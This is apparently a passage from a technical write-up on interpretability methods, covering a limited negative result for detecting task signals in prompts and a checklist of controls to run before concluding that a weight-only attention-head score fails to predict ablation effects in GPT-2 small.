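The negative result is limited because the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and because the method may miss real signals when they compete with an instruction. To check whether the method could detect a known task signal, Quirke added one to a Qwen prompt. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

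L0H0's large ablation effect wouldn't contradict a weight-only score that gave no evidence that the head adds or subtracts. The head is in the first layer, so its inputs are little more than token embeddings, and it may just supply something that later layers need to process the question.

### Checks before blaming the score

Suppose a head has a high copying score, but ablating it changes nothing. Several checks should come before any conclusion about the score:

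1. Confirm that the code changes only the target head's values before W_O, and that removing the intervention restores the original predictions. Huang's code includes automatic tests for both.
2. Measure log-probability on a task that the model can do, and record where the head attends. If it puts nearly all its attention on the first token, the test gives its OV matrix nothing to copy.
3. Compare the results on two halves of the examples. If they have a correlation of only 0.3, even a score that predicted the true effects perfectly would typically reach only about √0.3, or 0.55, with either half.
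4. Repeat the test with a different replacement value, and use denoising as well as noising.
5. Remove the head together with others that have similar scores, in case any one of them is enough.
6. Run the same ablations on random heads from the same layer and on an unrelated task. These controls matter most in the opposite case, when a head with a low score has a large effect.

If the test patches a direction instead of a whole head, it also needs the two comparisons from Makelov and colleagues' table.

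Most of this takes little compute. Huang's full set of experiments on GPT-2 small took under four minutes on a computer without a GPU. Removing heads in groups takes the most compute, because 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. A weight-only score can improve the causal test here by helping to identify heads that might do the same job and are worth removing together.
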